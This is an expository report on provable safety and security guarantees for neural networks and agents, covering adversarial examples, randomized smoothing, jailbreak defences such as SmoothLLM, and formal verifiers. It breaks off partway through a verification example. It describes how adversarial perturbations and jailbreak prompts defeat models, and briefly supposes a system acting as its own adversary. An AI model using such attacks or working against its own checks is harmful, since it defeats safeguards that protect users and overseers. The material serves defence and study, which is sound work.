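# Provable Safety and Provable Security for Neural Networks and AI Agents

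## What safety, security and a guarantee mean

Provable safety and provable security are research aims in computer science that share a method. A researcher specifies exactly what a system must not do, then proves mathematically that it will not do it under stated conditions. The proved statement is a guarantee. Testers, by contrast, try a system many times and infer from the results that it will keep behaving well. Safety guarantees concern unintended harm under conditions the system can be expected to meet, while security guarantees concern conditions an adversary has chosen to make the system fail. Engineers have had guarantees about physical machines for decades. In an introductory brief on AI safety, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the example of aircraft and cars, which engineers can validate to an extremely low chance of failure using control theory (the mathematics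 of steering physical systems). CSET added that nobody could yet produce anything similar for machine learning.

This report covers neural networks and the systems built from them. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The input is converted into numbers, which pass through each layer in turn to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules by which the network classifies a picture or completes a sentence, so even its designers cannot reliably predict what it will do with a new input, including one that closely resembles the training examples (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

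A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It is first trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further for a use such as a chatbot. An agent is a language model plus a program that connects it to tools. As Rescorla describes it, the program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model either answers or returns a structured request for one of the tools. The program runs that tool and sends the result back to the model, repeating this until the model answers. To book a meeting, an agent might call one tool to check two people's calendars and another to create the invitation. Song and White write in *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI* that tools change the kind of risk, because a bad output can now delete a file or send an email.

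### Two ways to draw the line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether the harm is intended. It defines AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attack. The paper illustrates the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message. If the concern is noise on the line, Alice also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something changed on the way.

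A checksum can detect accidental errors, but it is useless against Eve, who can intercept the message, alter it and compute a new checksum. To protect against her, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key she shares with Bob. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she cannot produce the number that Bob will accept.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing harm that a system might inflict on the world outside it, while security means protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. It is a safety failure when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a security failure when a stranger extracts private training records from a model.

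Under this definition, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, is clearly a security failure. Critics object that the bomb-making instructions such prompts extract are too naive and impractical to pose a real danger. Qi and colleagues answer that the restriction is a property of the system and that an attacker has broken it, whether or not anyone could build the bomb.

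A car might run a stop sign because its vision system misread a defaced sign. Song (2023) reported in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* that attacks on image recognition work in the physical world, so someone could cause such an error deliberately. Whether the case counts as a failure of safety or of security depends on the definition and on details that the car has no access to.

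| What happened | Sorted by intent | Sorted by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rust and old graffiti hide part of the sign; the car hits a cyclist | Safety | Safety |
| Someone put stickers on the sign to fool cars; the car hits a cyclist | Security | Security for the misreading, safety for the collision |
| Someone put stickers on the sign to fool cars; the junction is empty | Security | Security |

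The disagreement is in the middle row. Classified by intent, the whole episode is an attack, but classifying by direction splits it into two steps. Somebody first compromised the integrity of the car's recognition, and the car then harmed a person outside it, which Qi and colleagues assign to safety. Lin and colleagues are not quite consistent in applying their own definition. It limits safety to unintended harm, yet elsewhere in the paper they call the crash that follows a hijacking a safety failure, although the hijacker may well have intended it. Reading "unintended" as "unintended by the designers" would remove the inconsistency, but it would also make almost every successful attack a safety failure.

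The direction-based definition doesn't fully avoid intent, since it mentions malicious outsiders. Intent can also be hard to classify. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Rescorla, who also divides the field by whether input is malicious, calls the line blurry when a user asks for something without knowing that the designers meant to forbid it.

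Other sources use these terms even more loosely. Stanford University course slides use "AI safety" as an umbrella term for all efforts to prevent harm from AI, including harm from deliberate misuse. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats bias and hallucination as safety issues and adversarial threats as security issues. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, as Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) notes.

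### Why engineers kept the two apart

Older industries had practical reasons for separating safety from security, and Qi and colleagues take nuclear energy as their main example. Nuclear negotiators dealt with safety, the prevention of accidents, separately from security, the defence against malicious people. When American officials considered sharing techniques with other countries, safety technology was often easier to share, because information about security could expose weak points in America's own systems. The arrangement worked only if both sides understood the distinction, but Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for the two. Spiekermann points out that German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*) do too.

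Even in the nuclear field, there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms safety and security, according to the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The glossary limits security to intentional acts but defines safety to cover harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so sabotage of a reactor falls under both.

Differences in expertise and method also kept the fields separate. Aviation safety covers the condition of aircraft and the procedures for flying them, while aviation security covers screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering traditionally excluded malevolent behaviour, until events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Accident statistics are also more stable than attack statistics.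 Past failures of a valve are a fair guide to future ones, but burglars who read the statistics will change their methods.

When safety and security are handled separately, a problem that one side leaves out may be handled by nobody. American makers of medical devices already worked under a risk-management regime for safety, but cybersecurity became an explicit part of it only after the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 and Congress legislated in 2022. In AI research, a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, which a separate military programme funded. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared definitions of the two words for power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Anyone who wants to prove something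 therefore does better to write down the statement to be proved before deciding whether to call it safety or security.

### Three logical forms

A sticker placed by an attacker and a scrap of litter blown onto the sign can give the camera the same picture. The network receives only the picture, so its output cannot depend on anyone's motive. Accident and attack differ in how the picture is selected, and a formula can express that difference. Let F(x) = 1 if the system fails on input x, and F(x) = 0 if it does not.

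The *average-case form* limits how often failure happens:

P(F(x) = 1) ≤ ε, where x ∼ D

The probability distribution D describes how often each input occurs in use. The notation x ∼ D means that x is drawn at random according to D, P stands for probability, and ε is a small number such as one in a million.

The *all-inputs form* contains no probability:

F(x) = 0 for every x ∈ X

X is a set of inputs specified in advance, for example every picture that differs from a given photograph by no more than a certain amount. The system must handle every input in X, however rare.

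The *all-strategies form* concerns an opponent who can react:

F(A) = 0 for every A ∈ S

A strategy A is a procedure that picks an input, looks at what the system does, and uses that to pick the next input. F(A) = 1 if this exchange ends in failure. S is the class of strategies the guarantee covers, such as those that lack a certain password or those that stop after a thousand attempts. If chance plays a part, the requirement becomes P(F(A) = 1) ≤ ε for every A in S, where ε is small, so even the best strategy in the class rarely succeeds. The adversary can be any process that searches for failures, even one without a mind, and some researchers now worry that it could be the system itself.

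Alice's message illustrates all three. If noise scrambles a message completely at random, a standard 32-bit checksum fails to detect the change about once in 4.3 billion times, which is an average-case statement. The same checksum detects every burst of errors up to 32 bits long, which is an all-inputs statement about a limited set. Eve defeats the checksum every time by recomputing it.

The all-inputs form is false for the authentication code, because for every altered message, Bob would accept the number that the secret key would produce for it. The all-strategies form can still hold, because S contains only opponents who lack the key and have limited computing power, and they have no practical way of finding that number except by a very lucky guess. Cryptographers' proofs of this usually assume that some computation is hard. A security guarantee can therefore hold even when a fatal input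 exists, provided that nobody in the stated class can find it.

An all-inputs guarantee implies an average-case guarantee, with ε equal to zero, for any distribution confined to X. The converse does not hold because, in the standard argument given by Qi and colleagues, an attacker who controls the route to a fault can trigger it every time, even if it would occur by accident only one time in a million. For example, if a system handles a thousand requests a day and fails on one in a million, ordinary use will trigger the failure about once every three years, but someone who knows the failing request can trigger it at will.

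A single counterexample refutes a guarantee over all inputs, or a strict guarantee over all strategies, but not an average-case guarantee. This is why AI security researchers largely dismiss a defence once one attack gets past it.

Developers train for these targets in different ways. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over a distribution of data. Training against attacks minimises the largest loss that an adversary can cause, which Qi and colleagues call a minimax game. A system that does better on one goal can do worse on the other. Song reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under benign conditions but could be more vulnerable under adversarial ones, possibly because it was better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

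Safety work has mostly aimed at the average-case form of guarantee and security work at the other two, but only out of habit. A safety engineer would also welcome a proof that no input causes an accident.

### The five parts of a guarantee

The formulas leave much unstated, including what F counts as a failure. A fully stated guarantee needs a model of the system, a specification, an account of the environment or adversary, a method of proof, and a trusted base. A guarantee for a lift's door interlock has all five. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, describes an interlock as a mechanism that controls the order of events, so that one cannot happen before or during another. His example is a switch that breaks the circuit when someone opens the access door to high-voltage equipment. A lift can have such a switch at every landing.

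The model is a simplified mathematical description of the machine. Suppose an elevator serves ten landings, each with a door and a switch that conducts only while that door is closed. The ten switches are wired in series with the motor, and the car stands still without current. The specification is the precise statement of what must never happen, which here is that the car moves while a landing door is open. The environment is everything the outside world may do under the guarantee. Here, passengers may press any buttons in any order and pull at any door at any moment.

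The method of proof here is a short deduction. If the car moves, the motor has current; if the motor has current, all ten switches conduct; if all ten switches conduct, all ten doors are closed. Ten doors can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations, and the deduction shows, without testing them, that the car cannot move in any of the 1,023 that have a door open.

The rest is the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice but that the proof itself does not check. The switches must not stick in the conducting position, and the electrician must have followed the diagram. The proof also assumes that a car without current stands still, which is false while the brake is stopping it. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, since the guarantee depends on these things whether or not they deserve trust.

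Good design can shrink the trusted base. Rushby retells an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The program marks plant measurements that are out of bounds as "tripped", and certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. A naive version starts with nothing tripped and checks each measurement in turn. If it stalls halfway, it may leave a dangerous reading unmarked and the reactor running. A better version starts with everything tripped and clears each measurement only after finding it within bounds, so a stall leads to a needless shutdown. The naive version is safe only if it finishes, an assumption that the better version removes from the trusted base.

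The specification itself can be wrong, and Rushby stresses that even a perfectly reliable system may then be unsafe. For example, a lift satisfies the specification above even if its doors open onto an empty shaft while the car is parked three floors up.

Security changes what the designer must assume about the environment. The lift's guarantee does not cover a person who climbs into the shaft and bridges a switch with wire. To cover that person, the designer must replace the list of ordinary events with a threat model, which states what an adversary is assumed to know and be able to do (Rescorla adds what the adversary wants). The proof above then fails at its last step, because a bridged switch conducts even when its door is open. The designer might lock the shaft, which would make the lock part of the trusted base.

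A classic result from computer security shows how an attacker can defeat a system without invalidating its proof. Bell and La Padula's model, which Rushby summarises, assigns a secrecy level to every program and piece of data. A program may read only data at or below its own level and write only data at or above it, so no sequence of reads and writes can carry a secret to a lower level, even through many programs. The hardware that controls reading and writing belongs to the trusted base.

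A program with access to secrets can still leak them by making a shared processor busy and idle in a pattern, which a program without access decodes by timing its own work. Security engineers call this a covert channel. It involves no forbidden read or write, so the secret leaks even though the theorem still holds. Song and White assert that "no amount of attack sophistication can overcome a mathematical proof". That is correct about the statement proved, so a competent attacker has good reason to look for weaknesses in the model and the trusted base instead.

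With a neural network, the model of the system is easy to get and the specification is much harder, which is the reverse of the situation with a lift. A model of a lift is always an approximation, but a network's weights and the rule for combining them are already a mathematical description, exact up to the rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The lift's specification can be as short as "No movement while a door is open", whereas nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that show a stop sign. For an agent, the environment is a further problem because it includes every web page and email that anyone might write for the agent to read.

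## How random errors and deliberate attacks are related

No formula defines what a picture shows, so researchers who want to prove something about an image classifier usually settle for a weaker specification, that the label must not change when the picture barely changes. Ordinary neural networks fail to meet even this specification. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible change to a test picture can arbitrarily change a network's answer, and named such altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Other networks also misclassified many of them, including some networks trained on different pictures, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, shows a photograph of a peacock that a network labels correctly, and three copies that look identical but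 that it labels scorpion, Rottweiler and toaster.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to small effects adding up. An image classifier commonly takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, here scaled between 0 and 1. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is positive. An attacker can raise each number with a positive weight by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, and lower each number with a negative weight by the same amount. Nobody would see the difference, but all 150,528 changes push the total the same way, and together they move it by about 590 times the average size of a weight.

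If the attacker chose the directions at random, nearly all the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the total would typically move by about 1.5 times the size of one weight, so the deliberate change moves it nearly 400 times as far as a random change of the same length. Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but they tend to respond to small changes in almost the same way. An attacker who has the weights can find the most harmful direction with the same kind of calculation that training uses. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that testing a system with random changes alone is not enough.

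### From an error rate to a nearby error

Random testing is still informative, because the error rate it measures limits how far away the errors can be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied such a limit to Gaussian noise, which adds to each number in the picture an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (σ = 1) falls below t. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The bound is then:

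If μ < 1/2, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a set can grow when one adds every point within a distance r of it. Among all sets that the noise hits with probability μ, the slowest to grow is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Its probability rises from μ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). The set of inputs on which the network errs, whatever its shape, must grow at least as fast. At r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the formula gives Φ(0) = 1/2, so the enlarged error set has a probability of at least one half. The argument uses no fact about the network except its error rate.

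Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture. The noise typically has length σ√150,528, or about 97, and the bound is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Random changes of length about 97 cause an error only 1% of the time, but for at least half of the noisy copies, some further change of length 0.58 or less is enough to cause one. For 99% of the copies, some further change of length 1.16 or less is enough.

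Better training raises the bound surprisingly little. If the error rate fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, the bound would only rise from 0.58 to 1.19. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest errors could be more than 5.0 away. The bound disappears only if the error rate is exactly zero.

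However, the theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean picture they came from could in principle be far from any error. Noise of this kind almost always has a length between 96 and 98, so a network that failed only on changes longer than 97.4 would also have an error rate of about 1%. The error nearest to the clean picture would then be 97.4 away, although most of the noisy copies would be within 0.5 of an error.

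Real networks were much closer to the half-space. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the error nearest to the clean picture by following the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Most of the distances were near what a flat boundary would give. For one picture of a panda, noise of length 31 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246; the search found one at 0.189, and an error with a different label at 0.024. One exception was a handwritten-digit network trained against attacks, which resisted small changes but classified only 78% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinarily trained network.

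Defenders can use this relation to check a defence easily, by measuring the model's errors in random noise. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradient that attackers follow, without removing the errors. Ford and colleagues tested these defences in Gaussian noise and found that they didn't improve robustness to noise either.

The relation does not extend to every kind of accident. On pictures with severely reduced contrast, a network trained against attacks was 55% accurate, while an ordinary one was about 86% accurate. Security against small changes therefore does not imply safety in fog, or vice versa. The bound also proves only that a nearby error exists, and an attacker still has to find it.

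### Randomized smoothing

The same geometry can produce a guarantee. Randomized smoothing is a way of turning a classifier that does well in noise into one that provably resists small deliberate changes. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique with weaker bounds, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. It works as follows:

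1. Take any classifier f, an input x and a noise level σ.
2. Make many noisy copies of x and let f label each of them. The smoothed classifier g answers with the most common label.
3. From the counts, estimate a lower bound p_A on the probability of the most common label, and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other.
4. If p_A exceeds p_B, certify that g gives the same answer for every input within a distance R of x, where

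R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

To see why this holds, suppose that a classifier f has only two labels and that an attacker moves x by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that give the top label probability p_A before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, the same half-space as before. After the move, its top label has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius the general formula gives when p_B = 1 − p_A. Knowing only f's vote probabilities, nobody can certify a larger radius, because for any longer change some classifier has the same probabilities and switches its answer.

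For example, let σ = 0.25 and suppose that f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cheetah". The sample may overstate the true share, so the calculation uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, about 0.989, and sets p_B to 0.011. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29 and Φ⁻¹(0.011) is −2.29, R = 0.125 × 4.58, or about 0.57. With a share of exactly 99%, R would be 0.58. The earlier calculation gave the same number as the maximum distance from half of the noisy inputs to an error of f, whereas R is the minimum distance anyone must move x to change the answer of g.

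This is an all-inputs guarantee, where the set of inputs is a ball around one picture. The guarantee covers g but not f, which may still be fragile, so whoever deploys the system has to run the vote for every input. A hundred copies are usually enough for an answer, and voting with that many took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per picture. The system abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker inside the certified radius cannot make another label win, but Cohen and colleagues point out that he can make the vote close enough to force abstentions. An abstention may itself be harmful, for example when a car is approaching a junction.

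A smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being false, usually set at 0.1%, because it relies on a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which describes a method for computing certificates from the weights instead, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. The objection has some force when an attacker can choose among many pictures, since up to ten in ten thousand could have false certificates. The paper's claim that reducing this risk takes significantly more samples is less convincing. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of a false certificate. Doubling n therefore lets α fall from one in a thousand to one in a million with no loss of radius.

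### Results on ImageNet

Researchers usually compare these methods by their certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certificate covering a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so they had to train f on them, and this training lowered f's accuracy on clean pictures.

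Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the special training by placing a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. The theorem holds for any f, so the two models together can serve as f. The denoised images still differ slightly from the classifier's training images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that made these differences most misleading and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

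| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures, so each has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The gain since 2022 at radius 0.5 could be chance, but the gain at radius 3.0 is too large for that. These advances are substantial, but even the largest radius in the table covers only changes that a person would hardly notice. A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Ford and colleagues generated pictures at various distances from an original and found almost no perceptible difference below 5.0.

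Certification is slow as well. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds. Later work on ImageNet often uses 10,000 copies, but diffusion models increase the computation for each copy. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method needed 52 minutes for a single picture. The paper's own network denoises and classifies in one step. It improved on the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues by 5.3% on average and cut the computation by a factor of 85.

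Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, went further and replaced the repeated runs with a formula, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The formula treats most of the network as linear around the input. They justify this approximation for small noise, but noise of length 97 may not count as small. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but the accuracy of the approximation is now part of the trusted base, whereas the original theorem needed no assumption about f.

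### Other measures of distance

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single number, for example to 8/255, instead of limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker can then change every number by that amount, so the change can have a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. A certificate for this measure therefore equals the Euclidean radius divided by √d, where d is the count of numbers in the input. The cheetah's radius of 0.57 shrinks to less than half of one brightness step.

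Adding more noise does not solve this. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ. Covering a change of 8/255 to every pixel would therefore require a σ of about 3.2, which is about three times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise an image through that much noise.

Using a different kind of noise does not remove the dependence on the input dimension d either. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proved that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best possible dependence on d. The result covers p-norms, which measure the size of a change to the input by adding up the p-th powers of the individual changes and taking the p-th root. Euclidean length is the case p = 2, and the largest single change is the limit as p goes to infinity. For p above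 2, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p). *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that a proof can improve on this only by using more information than the vote probabilities.

Euclidean radii have a ceiling too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a theorem that limits them to 5/√d times a typical noise length for any symmetric noise. The length of Gaussian noise grows with √d, so its ceiling stays at roughly 5σ whatever the dimension. The limit therefore depends on how much noise the classifier can tolerate, and Cohen and colleagues observe that high-resolution pictures stay recognisable under more noise.

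In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) used a given amount of noise more effectively by adding less of it to the pixels that matter most for the label. Their certificates cover a stretched region instead of a ball, and they report up to 182.6% higher certified accuracy at large radii.

### Changes that keep the meaning

All of these measures compare the numbers in a picture, while people compare what it shows. Brightening every value by 10 of the 255 steps leaves a stop sign legible, but the change has a length of about 15, far beyond any radius in the table. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and turns black to white has a length of about 39. The defaced stop sign is therefore outside the guarantee, and so are ordinary accidents. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on Gaussian noise, and its accuracy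 on heavily corrupted pictures fell from 57% to 10% once the same pictures had been saved as compressed JPEG files. The guarantee is still true in all these cases, but its specification covers only a small part of what a user would mean by "the same picture".

With text, even defining a small change is difficult. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for them. For example, no word is 0.1 away from "delete". Altered characters can be counted, but the count is a poor guide to changes in meaning, since "now" and "not" differ by one letter, while a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with the original.

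One way to keep the original theorem is to leave the text unchanged. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied smoothing to models that take a picture and a question. It certified them against jailbreak-style attacks hidden in the picture, but not against changes to the text.

For text itself, the best-known attempt is SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes formally. The defender makes N copies of a prompt, alters a fixed share of the characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. If at least half of the copies fail to jailbreak the model, the defence holds. Let α now stand for the probability that a single altered copy fails. The probability that the defence holds is then

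Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With eleven copies and α = 0.7, the vote raises the chance of stopping the attack from 70% to 92%. With α = 0.4 it lowers the chance from 40% to 25%, because a majority vote strengthens whichever side is already ahead.

The guarantee therefore depends on α, which SmoothLLM derives by assuming that the harmful suffix stops working as soon as k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two kinds of attack, one that searches for effective strings of characters and one that works through meaning. The attacks' success rate declined exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters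 change, and estimates the figures from known attacks. This weaker assumption fits the evidence better, but it also changes the kind of guarantee, because figures fitted to past attacks need not hold for a new attack designed to survive misspelling.

The most recent version, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), gives a theoretical analysis that applies to any defence of this type. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on closed commercial models, and the paper reports success against attacks adapted to it. However, a vote can protect the model only if most altered copies of the attack fail, which depends on the attacker's wording. The theorem for image classifiers assumes that the attacker starts from a harmless photograph and can change it only slightly. A person attacking a chatbot writes the whole prompt, so there is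 no harmless original that it must stay close to.

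## Proving properties from a network's weights

Randomized smoothing works from a network's answers alone. A verifier works from its weights. It is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, or else to find an input on which the network fails. The user supplies a precondition P, which picks out the inputs that matter, and a postcondition that every output must satisfy. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the question for a network N as

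∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)),

where Q is the negation of the postcondition. In words: does any input that meets the precondition give an output that breaks the postcondition? If one does, the verifier can return it, and anyone can check it by running the network. If none does, the result is an all-inputs guarantee with no sampling error, and the inputs it covers need not surround a test picture.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false statement as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the statement. Verification is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

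### A network for avoiding collisions

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers first stored its advice in a huge table, which researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading relative to the unmanned aircraft's, and the speed of each. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

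Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them with a verifier called Reluplex. The third property has this precondition:

- The other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading is at least 3.10 radians from one's own, so it is flying almost directly towards one.
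- One's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's is at least 960.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, because that would be absurd advice for two aircraft about a second apart. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 of the networks and did not test it on the other three. Flight simulation could not have proved it, because the precondition covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds.

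Reluplex is named after the ReLU, the simplest common building block of neural networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The rest of an ACAS Xu network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can handle. Reluplex extends simplex by temporarily allowing a ReLU unit's output to differ from max(0, z), then correcting these violations one at a time. If repeated corrections fail, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative.

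The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In that competition, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

A network verifier's proof covers only the numbers that enter and leave the network. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), an engineer would also need to prove that the conversion between physical quantities and the network's inputs and outputs preserves the property, and that a network with this property keeps the aircraft apart in its actual surroundings.

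### Bounds and cases

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how modern verifiers work. Let

y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and let the property be y ≥ −0.5. It is true, since y equals 1 − |x| and never falls below zero, but a verifier has to establish it from the formula.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lowest and highest possible value for each unit in turn. Here, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the two highest values from 1 gives y ≥ −1, which is too weak to prove the property. The bound is correct, but y can never reach −1, because ReLU(x) equals 1 only at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) equals 1 only at x = −1. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that such overestimates lead these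 methods into "stupid mistakes".

Splitting the allowed inputs into two cases at x = 0 proves the property. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) is x, so y = 1 − x, which is at least 0. If x is between −1 and 0, y = 1 + x, which is also at least 0.

Linear bound propagation often avoids the split. It encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two constants. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. The ReLU then never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints:

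ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Substituting both lines gives

y ≥ 1 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.

The x cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, are functions of x. In a deeper network, a verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Much of the field builds on CROWN, which uses this method.

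Any line αz with α from 0 to 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), and the choice of α affects the upper bound on y. Using α = 1 for ReLU(x) and α = 0 for ReLU(−x) gives y ≤ 1 − x, which allows y to be as high as 2. Using the same α for both makes x cancel again and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good values of α by following a gradient, as training does for weights.

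Even the best lines can be too loose. Take

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

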